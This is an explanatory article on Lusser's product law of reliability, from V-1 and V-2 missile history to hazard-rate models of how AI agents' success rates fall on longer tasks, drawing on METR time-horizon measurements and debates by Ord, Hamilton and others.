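# Lusser's product law of reliability and compounding errors in long AI agent tasks

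## The product law and its origin in missile engineering

Lusser's law, or the product law of reliability, gives the reliability of a system that fails as soon as any one part fails. If the parts fail independently, the system's reliability, meaning how often it succeeds, is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. The law is named after Robert Lusser (1899–1969), a German aircraft engineer who worked on the V-1 flying bomb in the Second World War and on missile reliability in the United States in the 1950s. Engineers apply it to systems ranging from rockets to disk arrays. Researchers now use the same arithmetic to explain why AI agents, programs that carry out a job over many steps, often fail at long jobs even when they seldom err on a single step.

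Reliability here means the probability that a component or system performs its required function under operational conditions for a specified operating time, as Carhart (1952) defined it in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a paper for the American research institute RAND. His example was a rocket motor whose thrust has to stay within certain limits. Some motors start inside the limits and drift out of them, so a longer burn makes the same motor less reliable. Tighter limits and a rougher environment also lower its reliability, so a reliability figure means very little without a stated task and conditions.

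### Deriving the law

Take a system of n parts. Write A1 for the event that part 1 works, A2 for the event that part 2 works, and so on, and write R1, R2, ..., Rn for the probabilities of those events. Engineers speak of a series system when, as TU Berlin's *System Reliability* defines it, the system works if and only if all its parts work. Its reliability R is then the probability that all the events happen together, and that probability always splits up in the same way:

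P(A1 and A2 and ... and An) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × ... × P(An | A1 and ... and An−1)

The vertical bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the parts influence one another. The second factor is the reliability of part 2 among systems whose part 1 works, the third is the reliability of part 3 among systems whose parts 1 and 2 both work, and so on.

Now suppose the parts fail independently, so that the success of some parts gives no information about the others. Each conditional probability then shrinks to the plain reliability of that part, which gives Lusser's law:

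R = R1 × R2 × ... × Rn

With n parts of equal reliability p, the product is p to the power n. Assuming independence lets a manufacturer test valves and vacuum tubes on a bench, one kind at a time, and multiply the results before anyone has built a missile. Without that assumption, the manufacturer would have to test parts together to estimate the conditional probabilities in the chain rule.

Carhart used the multiplication to show how quickly a good component stops being good enough. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works about 60% of the time. With 300 such components it works about 5% of the time. He then ran the calculation backwards. The air forces of the day generally accepted that piloted aircraft would abort about 5% of their missions, so Carhart asked what a missile would need in order to do equally well. If one counts it as five large components (motor,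 control system, guidance system, fuze and warhead), each may fail about 1% of the time. If one counts 50 smaller components, each may fail only 0.1% of the time, which is to say that the average component has to be 99.9% reliable. The same arithmetic, extended to other cases:

| Parts in series | Each part 99% reliable | Each part 99.9% reliable | Each part 99.99% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
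| 50 | 61% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% | 97% |

A series system can be no more reliable than its least reliable component, a limit Carhart illustrated with the image of a chain and its weakest link. People tend to use this limit as an estimate of the system's reliability, but it is too high because the stronger parts sometimes fail too. According to an instrumentation textbook on the website Technocrazed, German missile designers first made this mistake and then switched to averaging the component reliabilities, which gives an even higher estimate. For two parts with reliabilities of 90% and 70%, the average is 80% and the weakest link is 70%, while the product is 63%.

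### The record of the V-2

Engineers in the 1940s had reason to worry about such numbers, because their rockets often failed. Carhart recounted the history of the V-2, the German ballistic missile. The first one, in July 1942, rose three feet and exploded, destroying the test station. The next two exploded at 16,000 feet. The fourth flew 170 miles and the fifth also succeeded, but the next 13 failed, leaving 2 successes in 18 firings, or 11%. After about 3,000 test and training firings and 62,000 design changes, the V-2 reached a reliability of 75 to 80% in combat. When Americans fired 68 captured V-2s at White Sands, New Mexico, after the war, only 32 succeeded, or 47%, even though the basic design was the same and German technicians helped.

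The product law would have applied to the V-2's roughly 30,000 parts if every one had been essential and had failed independently. A success rate of 11% would then mean that the average part failed about once in 14,000 firings, and 75% would mean about once in 104,000.

But that misdescribes many of the V-2's failures. About half of the V-2s that launched successfully in the development years broke up in the air, and the engineers needed about 300 launches to trace the breakups to an aerodynamic flaw in the design of the whole rocket, which better valves would not have fixed. At White Sands, investigators established the cause of only 6 of the 36 failures. The V-2 record shows that complicated missiles failed very often and that persistent work made them fail less, but nobody had the component data to check whether the failures followed the product law.

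### What the law requires

The formula applies to a machine only if the machine needs every part to work, the parts fail independently, and each part either works or fails.

Designers can add backups so that a system doesn't need every part to work, which engineers call redundancy. Carhart pointed out that a piloted aircraft has standby components and a copilot, while most missile components had no substitute. He gave the example of a guidance system with a reliability of 75%. If two are installed in parallel, so that one takes over when the other fails, the missile loses guidance only if both fail. The chance of that is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the pair is about 94% reliable, with no improvement in either unit. Carhart added that the device that switches between the units must itself be reliable. If it works nine times in ten when needed, the 94% drops to about 92%. The second unit also adds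 weight and cost, both of which matter in a missile.

Independence is harder to check by looking at a design. If two essential parts are each 90% reliable and fail independently, the system is 81% reliable. If they always fail together, say because the same voltage surge destroys both, the system is 90% reliable, because part 2 works whenever part 1 does. If they never fail in the same firing, one or the other fails in 20% of firings, so the system is 80% reliable.

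The range becomes very wide for longer chains. A system with fifty essential parts, each 99% reliable, can have a reliability anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the parts' failures overlap. Carhart's 60% assumes that failures are independent. The weakest-link rule gives the top of the range, where every failure comes from one shared cause. Carhart's design target depends much less on how failures overlap. If each of the fifty parts fails 0.1% of the time, the system fails at most 50 × 0.1% = 5% of the time, so a missile built from these parts meets the 95% goal whether or not their failures are independent.

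Shared causes of failure make a series system more reliable but a redundant one less reliable. Two guidance units that always fail together are 75% reliable, the same as a single unit. Kopp (1996), in *System Reliability and Metrics of Reliability*, describes a fatal example from 1944, the American P-38 fighter. It had a spare engine, but both engines depended on one electrical supply, whose only generator was mounted on one of them. If that engine failed, the pilot turned its propeller blades edge-on to the wind to reduce drag, and the electrical controls switched to a battery. When the battery ran out, the blades turned back and the aircraft crashed. A number of pilots died before a second generator, on the other engine, solved the problem.

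The product law also treats each part as either working or failed. Carhart discussed the practice of dividing missile failures into "aborts", where something goes drastically wrong, and mere inaccuracy. He thought the division useful in some cases but artificial, since marginal faults in components, such as those in the guidance, can add up to an abort. A slightly weak motor and a slightly biased gyroscope might each pass inspection but together cause the missile to miss its target. To use the formula, an engineer has to decide what counts as failure for each part, and the result depends on those decisions.

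### From parts to running time

Many systems do not divide naturally into discrete parts or steps. A pump, for example, runs continuously and may stop at any moment. The product law extends to such systems if one treats successive stretches of time as the links of the chain.

Cut a running time t into n equal stretches, and suppose that a system that has survived so far has a chance λt/n of failing in the next stretch. To get through the whole period it has to get through every stretch, which has probability (1 − λt/n) to the power n. As the stretches become shorter and more numerous, this expression approaches

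S(t) = exp(−λt)

where S(t) is the probability that the system is still working at time t. The number λ is the hazard rate: the chance of failing in the next small stretch, given no failure so far, per unit of time. In this derivation the hazard rate never changes, and the result is the constant-hazard model, in which survival falls exponentially.

Its half-life is the time at which half of such systems have failed. Setting exp(−λt) equal to 1/2 and solving gives

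half-life = ln 2/λ ≈ 0.693/λ

Pumps with a hazard rate of 1% per hour have a half-life of about 69 hours, so about half still run after 69 hours, a quarter after 138, and an eighth after 207. Because the hazard rate is constant, a pump that has already run for 69 hours has the same chance of lasting another 69 as a new one. The arithmetic is nearly the same for Carhart's missiles, with parts in place of hours. If each part is 99% reliable, a missile with 69 parts works about half the time.

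A constant hazard rate is an extra assumption, over and above the product law. If the rate changes with time, write it h(t). In each small interval dt the survival probability falls by h(t) × S(t) × dt, and adding up these losses gives

S(t) = exp(−∫h(u)du), with the integral running from 0 to t

This version holds for any smoothly varying hazard rate, just as the chain rule holds for any set of parts. The hazard rates of independent parts in series add up, so ten such pumps, all essential, have a combined hazard rate of 10% per hour and a half-life of about 7 hours. Redundancy changes the shape of the curve as well as its level. If two pumps run side by side where one would be enough, each with a constant hazard rate λ, the pair's hazard rate starts at zero, because a single failure still leaves a working pump. It then climbs towards λ as it becomes more likely that only one pump is left.

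The failure rate of real equipment is often not constant. Kopp describes early hardware failures ("infant mortality"), random failures with exponentially distributed times, and later failures from wear. Plotted over a lifetime, the failure rate looks like a bathtub seen from the side. The US military's handbook for predicting electronic failures nevertheless used exponential failure times. According to an appendix from the US National Academies, its compilers used curve fitting to get one generic constant rate for each type of component. That made calculation easy, but it is a convention, and only failure data can show whether it suits a particular device. Kopp calls the statistical models of hardware irrelevant to software. A program can run for years with a fatal bug until a particular set of conditions triggers it.

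### Lusser, Pieruschka and the V-1

Accounts of the law's origin disagree on nearly every point, including Lusser's profession. *A brief history of reliability* gives the version of Høyland and Rausand (1994), in which a group under Wernher von Braun was developing the V-1 and the first ten missiles all failed, exploding on the launching pad or coming down in the English Channel. The group called in Lusser, "a mathematician", as a consultant, and he quickly derived the product law. Høyland and Rausand attribute the account of the failures to postwar reports.

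Reid Collins, a former television correspondent who had interviewed Lusser, gave a different account in The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law* (2003). He described Lusser as an aircraft engineer who had worked for Messerschmitt and Heinkel, quarrelled with both, and engineered the V-1 himself. Kopp traces the discovery to tests of a different missile, the V-2.

According to the foreword of the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998), the V-1 team built its model on a theory by Erich Pieruschka. The theory is the product law for equal parts: if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x) to the power n. The foreword adds that the resulting formula is sometimes called Lusser's law, but more often the formula for a series system. The textbook on Technocrazed also describes Pieruschka as the mathematician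 who helped to formulate the law.

Lusser was an aircraft designer, and the V-1 came from the aircraft maker Fieseler and the engine maker Argus, while von Braun's project was the V-2. The story of the outside mathematician therefore fits Lusser badly. It would fit Pieruschka better, and later writers may have merged the two men, though that is a guess.

Lusser's American years are better documented. According to Collins, he arrived in 1948, worked for the Navy and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and joined von Braun in 1953 at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, where he headed the reliability section. GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, credits him with numerous papers on reliability theory and its application. Pieruschka was also at Redstone. A speaker at the *6th Joint Military-Industry Guided Missile Reliability Symposium* (1960) cited his 1955 paper on how to divide money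 among missile reliability programs.

The wartime derivation is known from accounts written about half a century later, which do not settle who first wrote the formula down or for which missile. Carhart multiplied component reliabilities in July 1952 without mentioning Lusser or Pieruschka, so American engineers were treating the calculation as common knowledge by then. Probability theorists had already been multiplying the chances of independent events for more than two centuries. Lusser and Pieruschka can only have contributed the application to machines and the insistence that designers take the answer seriously.

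Lusser took the product law very seriously. In the mid-1950s, while working for Wernher von Braun, who wanted to send people to the moon, he told Collins that "man can never go to the moon, let alone to the Mars." He thought too much could go wrong. His daughter recalled that he was completely convinced re-entry would not work. He died in January 1969, and in July of that year two astronauts walked on the moon and returned safely.

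The multiplication was correct, but the forecast also depended on two assumptions that do not follow from the law, one about how reliable parts could ever become and the other about how many of them a spacecraft would have to rely on without a backup. Carhart had already listed ways around both: better components, simpler designs with wider safety margins, better-trained crews, and standby units.

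Components improved a great deal. According to GlobalSpec, electronic gear on wartime bombers ran for no more than 20 hours without trouble, while later equipment averaged more than 950. If those figures are treated as average times to failure under a constant hazard rate, the chance of completing a ten-hour mission rose from about 61% to about 99%. At the scale that worried Lusser, a craft with a million essential parts, each failing independently once in a million flights, would succeed only 37% of the time. If each part failed once in a hundred million flights, the craft would succeed 99% of the time. The product law gives both results, and it doesn't limit how reliable engineers can make each part.

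## Per-step errors and the half-life of AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in steps, which take the place of the missile's parts in the popular version of the product law. An agent fixing a software bug might search the code, open a file, edit it, run the tests, read the results, and repeat. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, and any wrong step ruins the task. It then completes a task of n steps with probability p to the power n. At 95% per step, the agent completes about 60% of 10-step tasks, 36% of 20-step tasks and 0.6% of 100-step tasks.

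Practitioners often explain agent failures this way. Some cite Lusser by name, as in the Towards Data Science article "The Math That's Killing Your AI Agent". The 95% figure is only an illustration, and whether real agents fail as the formula predicts depends on several assumptions behind the calculation.

### The premises of the argument

The argument assumes that the task divides into separate steps, that every step has the same success rate, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that the agent never repairs an error.

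Assuming equal success rates is mostly a convenience, since one can multiply unequal rates just as easily, but averaging them first gives the wrong answer. If an agent gets nineteen steps right 99% of the time and a twentieth only 50% of the time, it completes the task 41% of the time. Its average success rate per step is 96.6%, and multiplying that average over twenty steps gives 50%.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on where people should check the work of AI agents, defines p as the probability of getting a step right given that all the earlier steps went right. With this definition, the chain rule gives p to the power n as the chance of getting all n steps right, whether or not the steps are independent. If p is only a minimum for each step, p to the power n is a minimum for the task. With p at 95%, an agent can take 13 steps and still have at least an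 even chance of making no errors. However, p has to be measured during runs in which every earlier step went right, because testing each step on its own with clean inputs measures a different probability.

An agent that can repair its errors will do better than the formula predicts, because a run with a wrong step may still succeed. The premise that any wrong step makes the run fail is doubtful for coding agents, which see error messages and failed tests.

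Another problem with dividing a task into steps is that nothing in the task fixes how many steps it has. Twenty actions by a coding agent could also count as five cycles of editing and testing. At 95% per action, a cycle of four actions succeeds 81% of the time, and five such cycles give the same 36% as the twenty actions. But someone who applied the 95% to each cycle would get 77%, so a per-step success rate means little unless one knows how big the steps are.

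### METR's time horizon

Measuring a task's length in time avoids the need to count its steps. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time a skilled human needs to complete the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

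METR timed professionals with about five years of relevant experience as they made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. For 21 tasks without timings, the researchers used their own estimates.

Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

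P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and the researchers estimate h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon, T50. A larger β makes the success rate fall more steeply around that point. The formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. The 80% horizon, T80, is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

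A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes humans, not how long the agent works. According to METR's web page of running measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The humans also start each task with little context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the code's maintainers did.

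In the 2025 paper, T50 rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (April 2025), doubling about every 207 days, or seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) combined its old estimates for the earliest models with results from a larger set of tasks and got a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

The pace has since picked up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), an update from METR, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed the new tasks because, as it had warned in May, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the old ones.

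METR's trend in time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in the analysis, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

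### Ord's constant-hazard model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what it means for an agent to manage an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, if the longer task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row. To explain METR's results, he proposed a model with a single parameter, in which the agent runs the same small risk of failing for every minute the task would take a human.

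This is the same constant-hazard model used for the pumps, with minutes of human work in place of running hours. An agent with hazard rate λ succeeds at a task of length t with probability exp(−λt), and its half-life is T50, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a T50 of 59 minutes, which implies a failure risk of about 1.2% per minute of human work.

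Ord pointed out that the model doesn't require a task to divide into equal subtasks. It is enough that the chance of getting through a stretch of work depends only on the total length of the stretch, however one divides it. If S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, this condition says that

S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

for any two lengths a and b. The only continuous declining curves that satisfy it are exponential ones. Take an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes and give it a one-hour task. Seen as a single piece of work, the task has a 50% chance of success. Seen as six 10-minute subtasks, it has six chances of 89%, which multiply to 50%. One could also split it into a 20-minute subtask, with a 79% chance, and forty 1-minute subtasks, with a 98.9% chance each, and the product would again be 50%. Smaller steps automatically have higher success rates, so the trouble with counting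 steps goes away.

Setting a = b = t gives S(2t) = S(t)², so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds at 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds at 81% of two-hour tasks. Ord used this rule to answer his question about longer tasks. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so two days of work is longer than its 50% horizon.

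The model also fixes how far an agent's horizon shrinks when a user demands more reliability. The longest task at which the agent succeeds with probability p is the length T_p that solves exp(−λT_p) = p, so T_p = −ln p/λ. If one divides this by the horizon for another success rate q, the hazard rate cancels:

T_p / T_q = ln p / ln q

The ratio is therefore the same for every agent. The table applies it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's half-life of 59 minutes and to a half-life of 27 hours, the top of METR's range in November 2026.

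| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 | If T50 is 59 minutes | If T50 is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 9 minutes | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | 51 seconds | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 5 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

On this model, an agent that succeeds at half of 27-hour tasks reaches a 99% success rate only on tasks that take less than half an hour. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the maximum task length about ten times shorter.

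Nobody has checked the bottom rows against METR's data. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks or a small change in method could alter the result substantially.

### How well the model fits

Ord checked the predicted ratio of T80 to T50, 0.32, against the 2025 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its T50 was 59 minutes and its T80 was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he judged close enough given how noisy the estimates were. However, this was one of the closer fits. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while under the constant-hazard model they should be about three times shorter.

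In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of a fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. On the original tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's corrected horizons are about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, according to Li and colleagues. The ratio is now 0.36, which is slightly above the prediction, whereas the earlier ratio was below it.

The ratio is weak evidence either way, because a correction to the fitting procedure can move it across the predicted value. METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so their ratio depends entirely on the estimated steepness β. The correction has an even larger effect at high reliability. Extending METR's curve for this model to 99% gives a horizon of about 38 seconds with the old figures and about two minutes with the corrected ones. An exponential curve with the corrected half-life gives 48 seconds.

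Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents and compared the fits by eye. The exponential curves fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curves and others worse, and he judged the two about equally good overall. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one adjustable parameter, while METR's has two. He called his results "merely suggestive" and asked for a formal statistical test. Researchers have since run such tests, and in 2026 Ord changed his view.

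The human attempts fitted the model less well. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would then give 25% at 3 hours, about 6% at 6 hours and about 0.4% at 12 hours, but people still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord suggested that humans may be better than AI agents at correcting subtasks they got wrong earlier.

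Another explanation he gave is that the human curve mixes people of different ability. In an invented example, half of the people have a half-life of 20 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 12 hours. Together they succeed 48% of the time at 1.5 hours and 25% of the time at 12 hours, although each person has a constant hazard rate. The shape of the human curve alone is therefore not enough evidence that people recover from errors better than machines do.

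Tasks differ in a similar way. METR gives the example of an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, with a T50 of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task carried the same risk per human-minute, the agent would have a 40% to 63% chance of success on each. Over the six attempts METR currently makes per task, it would then succeed every time on at most 7% of the tasks. The risk per minute must therefore vary a great deal from task to task. Ord allowed for this in a footnote, saying that the hazard rate might be constant within each task even if the average success rate over many tasks does not fall exponentially.

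Using human time to measure task length is also a problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Under a constant hazard rate, an agent that succeeds at 95% of 2-minute tasks should succeed at only 46% of 30-minute tasks, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.

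Another difficulty is that METR's curves compare different tasks. An engineer can watch one pump and note when it stops. METR records whether an agent completed a 10-minute task and whether it completed a separate one-hour task, but the fitted curve doesn't show when in the hour the agent went wrong. Reading it as a survival curve requires assuming that the first ten minutes of the long task are about as risky as the whole short task.

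METR's choice of tasks makes this assumption less safe. METR excludes work that is easy to split up, so it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Such a task might get harder as it goes on, or easier once the agent understands the system.

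Ord took the exponential fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to pass, and that the agents of 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes. This inference is the weakest part of his argument. Such a chain of subtasks would produce an exponential curve, but so could other mechanisms, and METR's success rates alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

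### Exponential decay and rapid progress

The exponential decline describes how a single agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The hazard rate can still fall from one model to the next, and each time it halves, the task length an agent can complete at any given success rate doubles. The decline therefore doesn't imply that long tasks will stay out of reach, as Lusser's similar reasoning led him to conclude about the moon.

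An agent with a half-life of one hour completes an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time. The success rate rises to 6% with a half-life of two hours, 25% with four hours, 50% with eight hours, and 71% with sixteen hours. These four doublings of the half-life would take a little over 14 months at METR's latest rate. Anyone following only this task would see the agent go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding, even though its hazard rate fell steadily.

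Horizons can all grow in the same proportion even if the hazard rate changes during a task. In the version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) published by the research organisation Forethought, Ord explained that cutting the hazard rate by some factor at every point in a task stretches the whole success curve by that factor, whatever the curve's shape. Kwa and colleagues found nearly equal doubling times, 207 days for T50 and 204 days for T80. This fits a hazard rate that halves about every seven months, but it isn't evidence that the rate is constant during a task rather than changing.

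The constant-hazard model also gives an estimate of how long high reliability takes to arrive. Since T80 is 0.32 of T50, T80 has to double about 1.6 times to reach the present length of T50, and T99 has to double about 6.1 times. Using the seven-month doubling time of 2025, Ord estimated that T80 reaches any given length about one year after T50 does, T90 about two years after, T99 about four and T99.9 about six.

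Those delays shrink if progress is faster. With METR's newer doubling time of 3.6 months, Ord's formula gives about 6 months for T80, 10 for T90, 22 for T99 and 34 for T99.9 (this recalculation appears in neither source). If the pace held and the hazard rate were constant, agents would go from succeeding at half of all 27-hour tasks in November 2026 to succeeding at 99% of them by about September 2028.

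## Whether the risk of failure changes during a task

The forecast of 99% reliability on 27-hour tasks by September 2028 assumes that the hazard rate stays constant during a task. One can check that by fitting a curve whose hazard rate is free to change. Survival analysts often use the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s is the scale, the task length at which the success rate has fallen to 37%, and k is the shape. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1). If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula becomes Ord's exponential curve. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k at 0.6, the risk per minute drops by 24% each time the agent's progress through the task doubles.

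The risk of failure could plausibly fall or rise during a task. An agent that misreads a task will probably fail early, so getting through the first hour may be a sign that it understood the task. But small errors can also accumulate until the work is beyond repair.

### Hamilton's fits and Ord's change of view

Hamilton (2026) took the idea of a changing hazard rate from cancer research. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better error correction. Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data to test whether larger AI models are also more resistant to failure over long tasks.

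Hamilton estimated a k below 1 for every model and for humans. Leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a value of about 0.37, so the risk seemed to fall during a task for both, but faster for humans. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but their k was no lower. Hamilton warned against reading too much into this, because he was estimating two correlated parameters from limited data, and the weakest models failed almost immediately.

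These results changed Ord's mind, and in February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model, with most values around 0.6. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well. One result still puzzled him. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent T50 but only an average T80. A low, humanlike k would explain this, but its k was similar to that of other agents.

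On a Weibull curve the ratio of two horizons is

T_p / T_q = (ln p / ln q)^(1/k)

which gives the following values:

| | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at half of T50 | 71% | 63% | 58% |
| Success at twice T50 | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at eight times T50 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| T80 as a share of T50 | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/21 |
| T99 as a share of T50 | 1/69 | 1/1,160 | 1/93,000 |

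For a given T50, a lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than T50 and lowers it on shorter ones. An agent with a T50 of 27 hours would have a T99 of 23 minutes under a constant hazard rate but only 84 seconds with k at 0.6. At METR's latest rate of progress, the lower k would delay 99% success on 27-hour tasks from September 2028 to about December 2029.

The last column matches METR's human data well in the middle, where success fell from about 50% at 1.5 hours to just over 20% at 12 hours. But the bottom row would mean that the same people are 99% reliable only at tasks shorter than 0.06 seconds, so the curve is evidently useless at that end.

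### Horizons at 99% reliability

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one. Each curve fit 7 models better than the other did, and an analysis of all the models together slightly favoured the logistic. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry tested how well various curves predicted results on groups of similar tasks left out of the fitting. The Weibull and the logistic again did about equally well.

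The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success and separate towards the ends. According to Ord, T99 is one twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic, which in the example above means 84 seconds instead of 28 minutes. He slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data, but he called horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

In a January note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) estimated that measuring T99 directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, a perfect agent would score 98% and its T99 would be measured as zero. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, compared with the 228 in METR's suite.

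Rare failures on easy tasks also affect the fitted curve for longer tasks. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. Its T80 nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its T50 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve is close to 100% for very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fit, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length.

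### How differences between tasks imitate a falling hazard rate

Better data on the tails still wouldn't show whether the hazard rate falls within a task, because METR's curves average over tasks of unequal difficulty. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.999 on half of all tasks and 0.98 on the other half, and any wrong step fails the task. At 100 steps it succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 52% on average. At 200 steps it succeeds at 82% and 2%, or 42% on average. With a single constant hazard rate for all tasks, success would fall from 52% at 100 steps to 27% at 200. A Weibull curve through the two averages has a k of about 0.41, close to the human value, even though the hazard rate is constant within each task.

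The average risk falls because runs on hard tasks tend to fail first. It starts at 1.05% per step. By step 100, about 87% of the runs still going are on easy tasks, so the average has fallen to 0.34%, and by step 200 it is 0.14%. This effect is well known in demography. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explained in *Heterogeneity's Ruses* that the people, animals or machines at highest risk tend to leave a group first, so the group's mortality can follow a very different pattern from that of its members.

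Ord had allowed for this in his footnote to *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*. Hamilton's values of k are what one would expect if the hazard rate were constant within each task, so they are weak grounds for rejecting that hypothesis. The flatter curve is still the better predictor of how an agent will do on a random task of a given length, but it doesn't show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works.

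Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because tasks labelled "two hours" include some that are much shorter and some that are much longer. METR estimated that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4.

How much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty is disputed. In a LessWrong post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) gave every task its own difficulty and estimated two 80% horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR's original figure was 15 minutes, and Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

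METR's researchers objected in the comments that they fit their curve to all the tasks of each length, so it already comes close to describing a random task. Moss accepted that METR's method does not describe the average task, but doubted that it describes a random one. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because Moss had included tasks with estimated times and he had not.

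### The evidence from repeated runs

Running an agent several times on the same task helps show whether it fails because of random slips or because the task is too hard. If failures are random slips, an agent with a 50% success rate should succeed on some attempts at a task and fail on others. If the task is too hard for the agent, it should fail every time.

In the example with easy and hard tasks, an agent could attempt each 100-step task six times. If every task had the average success rate of 52%, the six attempts would all succeed or all fail on 3% of tasks. With half the tasks easy and half hard, this would happen on 49% of tasks. One attempt per task could not distinguish the two cases, because the average success rate is the same in both.

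Nguyen and Fithian counted how often this happens in METR's data. If every run were independent and its chance of success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, about 60% of the sets of runs should have contained only successes or only failures. The expected figure is this high because agents almost always succeed at very short tasks and fail at very long ones. In fact, 83% did. As with GPT-5's runs, the likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, although the runs could also have had the same outcome for another reason, such as a shared technical fault.

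A high rate of unanimity shows that tasks differ, but it doesn't directly show whether the hazard rate rises or falls within a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) found a way to infer this from the rate of unanimity.

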